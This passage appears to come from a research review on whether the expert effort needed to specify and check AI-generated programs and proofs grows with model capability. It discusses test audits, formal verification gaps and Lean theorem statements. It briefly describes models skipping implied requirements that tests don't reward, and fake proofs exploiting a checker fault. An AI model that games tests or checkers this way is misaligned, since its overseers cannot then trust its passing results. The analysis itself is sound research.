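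This is the main reason the paper gives for a weakness of the lighter version. About half of the programs that this version rejected had survived the full audit. If an expert spent ten minutes on each of its 1,863 rejections, the review would take 310 hours, or more than six minutes for each of the 2,931 programs, and the increase in $m$ would cancel most of the saving in $S$. Reviewing the tests would be much quicker than reviewing the rejected programs. For example, one sentence from the task's author about the scrolling flag would settle all 30 cases.

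*TestJack* has a rule for recognising unclear instructions without an expert. If the instructions don't state a requirement and more than half of the models ignore it, the rule treats the instructions as unclear and doesn't reject the program. This is reasonable when the models couldn't have known about the requirement. But, as *TestJack* acknowledges, models may also recognise an implied requirement and skip it because the tests give no credit for it. If most models learned the same shortcut, the rule wouldn't reject any of their programs for it. The method could then fail in just the situation premise 2 describes, unless someone who knows what the user wanted checks the cases where the rule finds the instructions unclear.

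Experts still have to say what they want, confirm that the reference solutions do it, and settle disputes about what they meant. In *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026), Hao Wang, who co-wrote *TestJack*, says the field needs "better specification engineering". None of these studies measured the experts' work for more than one generation of models, so they don't show whether it grows with each generation.

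### Gaps in formal specifications

A formal specification states a program's requirements in mathematical language, so a computer can check a proof that the program meets them for every possible input. Experts then don't have to choose test inputs, but they can still leave a requirement out of the specification.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that run across several computers and have machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave incorrect results. The bugs were in the specifications, in auxiliary tools, and in the unproven code that connects each system to the outside world. None was in the proven protocols, according to a passage of the paper quoted in a mailing-list post by Faria (2017), *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally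 Verified Distributed Systems*. Fonseca and colleagues had searched specifically for protocol bugs during an effort that lasted more than eight months. That figure is calendar time, not expert hours, but records of how long such a search takes are rare.

A specification can guarantee too little, according to lecture notes in MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*. One of their examples is the condition that a system carries out a request at most once. If the specification omits this condition, a bank's system could make the same payment twice without contradicting its proof.

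The WPA2 standard for protecting Wi-Fi connections had a similar problem. Researchers had proved important security properties of the exchange in which two devices agree on a key. In 2017, others showed that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using. This reset a counter that must never repeat a value, which let the attacker decrypt some traffic. The attack didn't reveal the key, so the proof that the key stayed secret was still correct, but the proof didn't cover how often a device could install the same key.

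In both cases, the gap existed because people had overlooked something they cared about, not because a machine was optimizing against the specification. Other people took a long time to notice it. A strong optimizer might find such gaps faster, whether it worked for an attacker or for the expert who wrote the specification.

Formal methods still did well on the parts they covered. Fonseca and colleagues contrast the absence of protocol bugs with what they found in unverified systems. Jones (2017), replying to Faria on the mailing list, objected that the fair comparison is with other methods of checking given the same resources. The objection is reasonable because proofs have traditionally taken a great deal of work. Slides from the University of Washington describe one of the three systems, Verdi, which its developers used to build a program that keeps copies of data consistent. The program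 took about 1,000 lines, but the proof of one main property took 5,000 lines and the proof of another took 30,000.

A model could take over writing most of those lines. A computer checks the proof, so experts wouldn't have to read the 30,000 lines even if a model wrote them all. They would still have to read the statement of what the proof establishes, and check the code and tools that the proof assumes are correct.

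### Theorems and stronger provers

Mathematics is a clear counterexample to the idea that stronger optimizers need longer specifications. The claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes takes one line to state, and a formal version is not much longer. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so if it works correctly, no amount of optimization can get a proof of a false statement accepted. A stronger prover finds proofs that a weaker one would miss, but the theorem doesn't need another clause to rule out invalid proofs. In the earlier formula for accepted work, $f$ stays at zero while $c$ rises.

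This depends on stating the theorem correctly. In Lean, a language for formal proofs, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. So Lean will accept a proof that two different natural numbers can have a difference of zero. A mathematician who overlooks this rule could write a theorem that has an easy but worthless proof, and a stronger prover may be more likely to find that proof. But the mathematician only has to correct the statement once, and the corrected version will work for all later provers.

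The proof checker can have faults too, like the one behind the fake proofs in the Google DeepMind experiment. Repairing it is still worth the effort because all theorems can share one checker. In the cost model, $S$ may be large for a reliable checker, but $N$ is the number of proofs that anyone ever runs through it.

A more ambitious theorem may need a longer statement. To prove that a compiler is correct, for example, someone has to define formally what programs mean in both the original language and the machine's instructions. The statement's length depends on what is being proved, not on how strong the prover is. But people will probably give stronger provers more ambitious theorems, so specification effort could rise with capability even if no prover exploited a gap in a specification.

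The exception also covers only work that a computer can check in this way. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a computer can verify. Epoch can therefore test AI systems without having people read each proof, but it has to leave out every problem that fails this condition.

First Proof, an experiment in which mathematicians assessed solutions produced with AI, had no such restriction. The organisers began without a formal grading process and found that some solutions were nearly impossible to check, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. They decided to use human referees for the second round. Each referee has to read the argument, so nearly all the expert time is in $m$, which may grow as the arguments become longer and stranger. If the model also wrote its proof in a formal language, referees could skip most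 of that reading and check that the formal theorem matches the original question.
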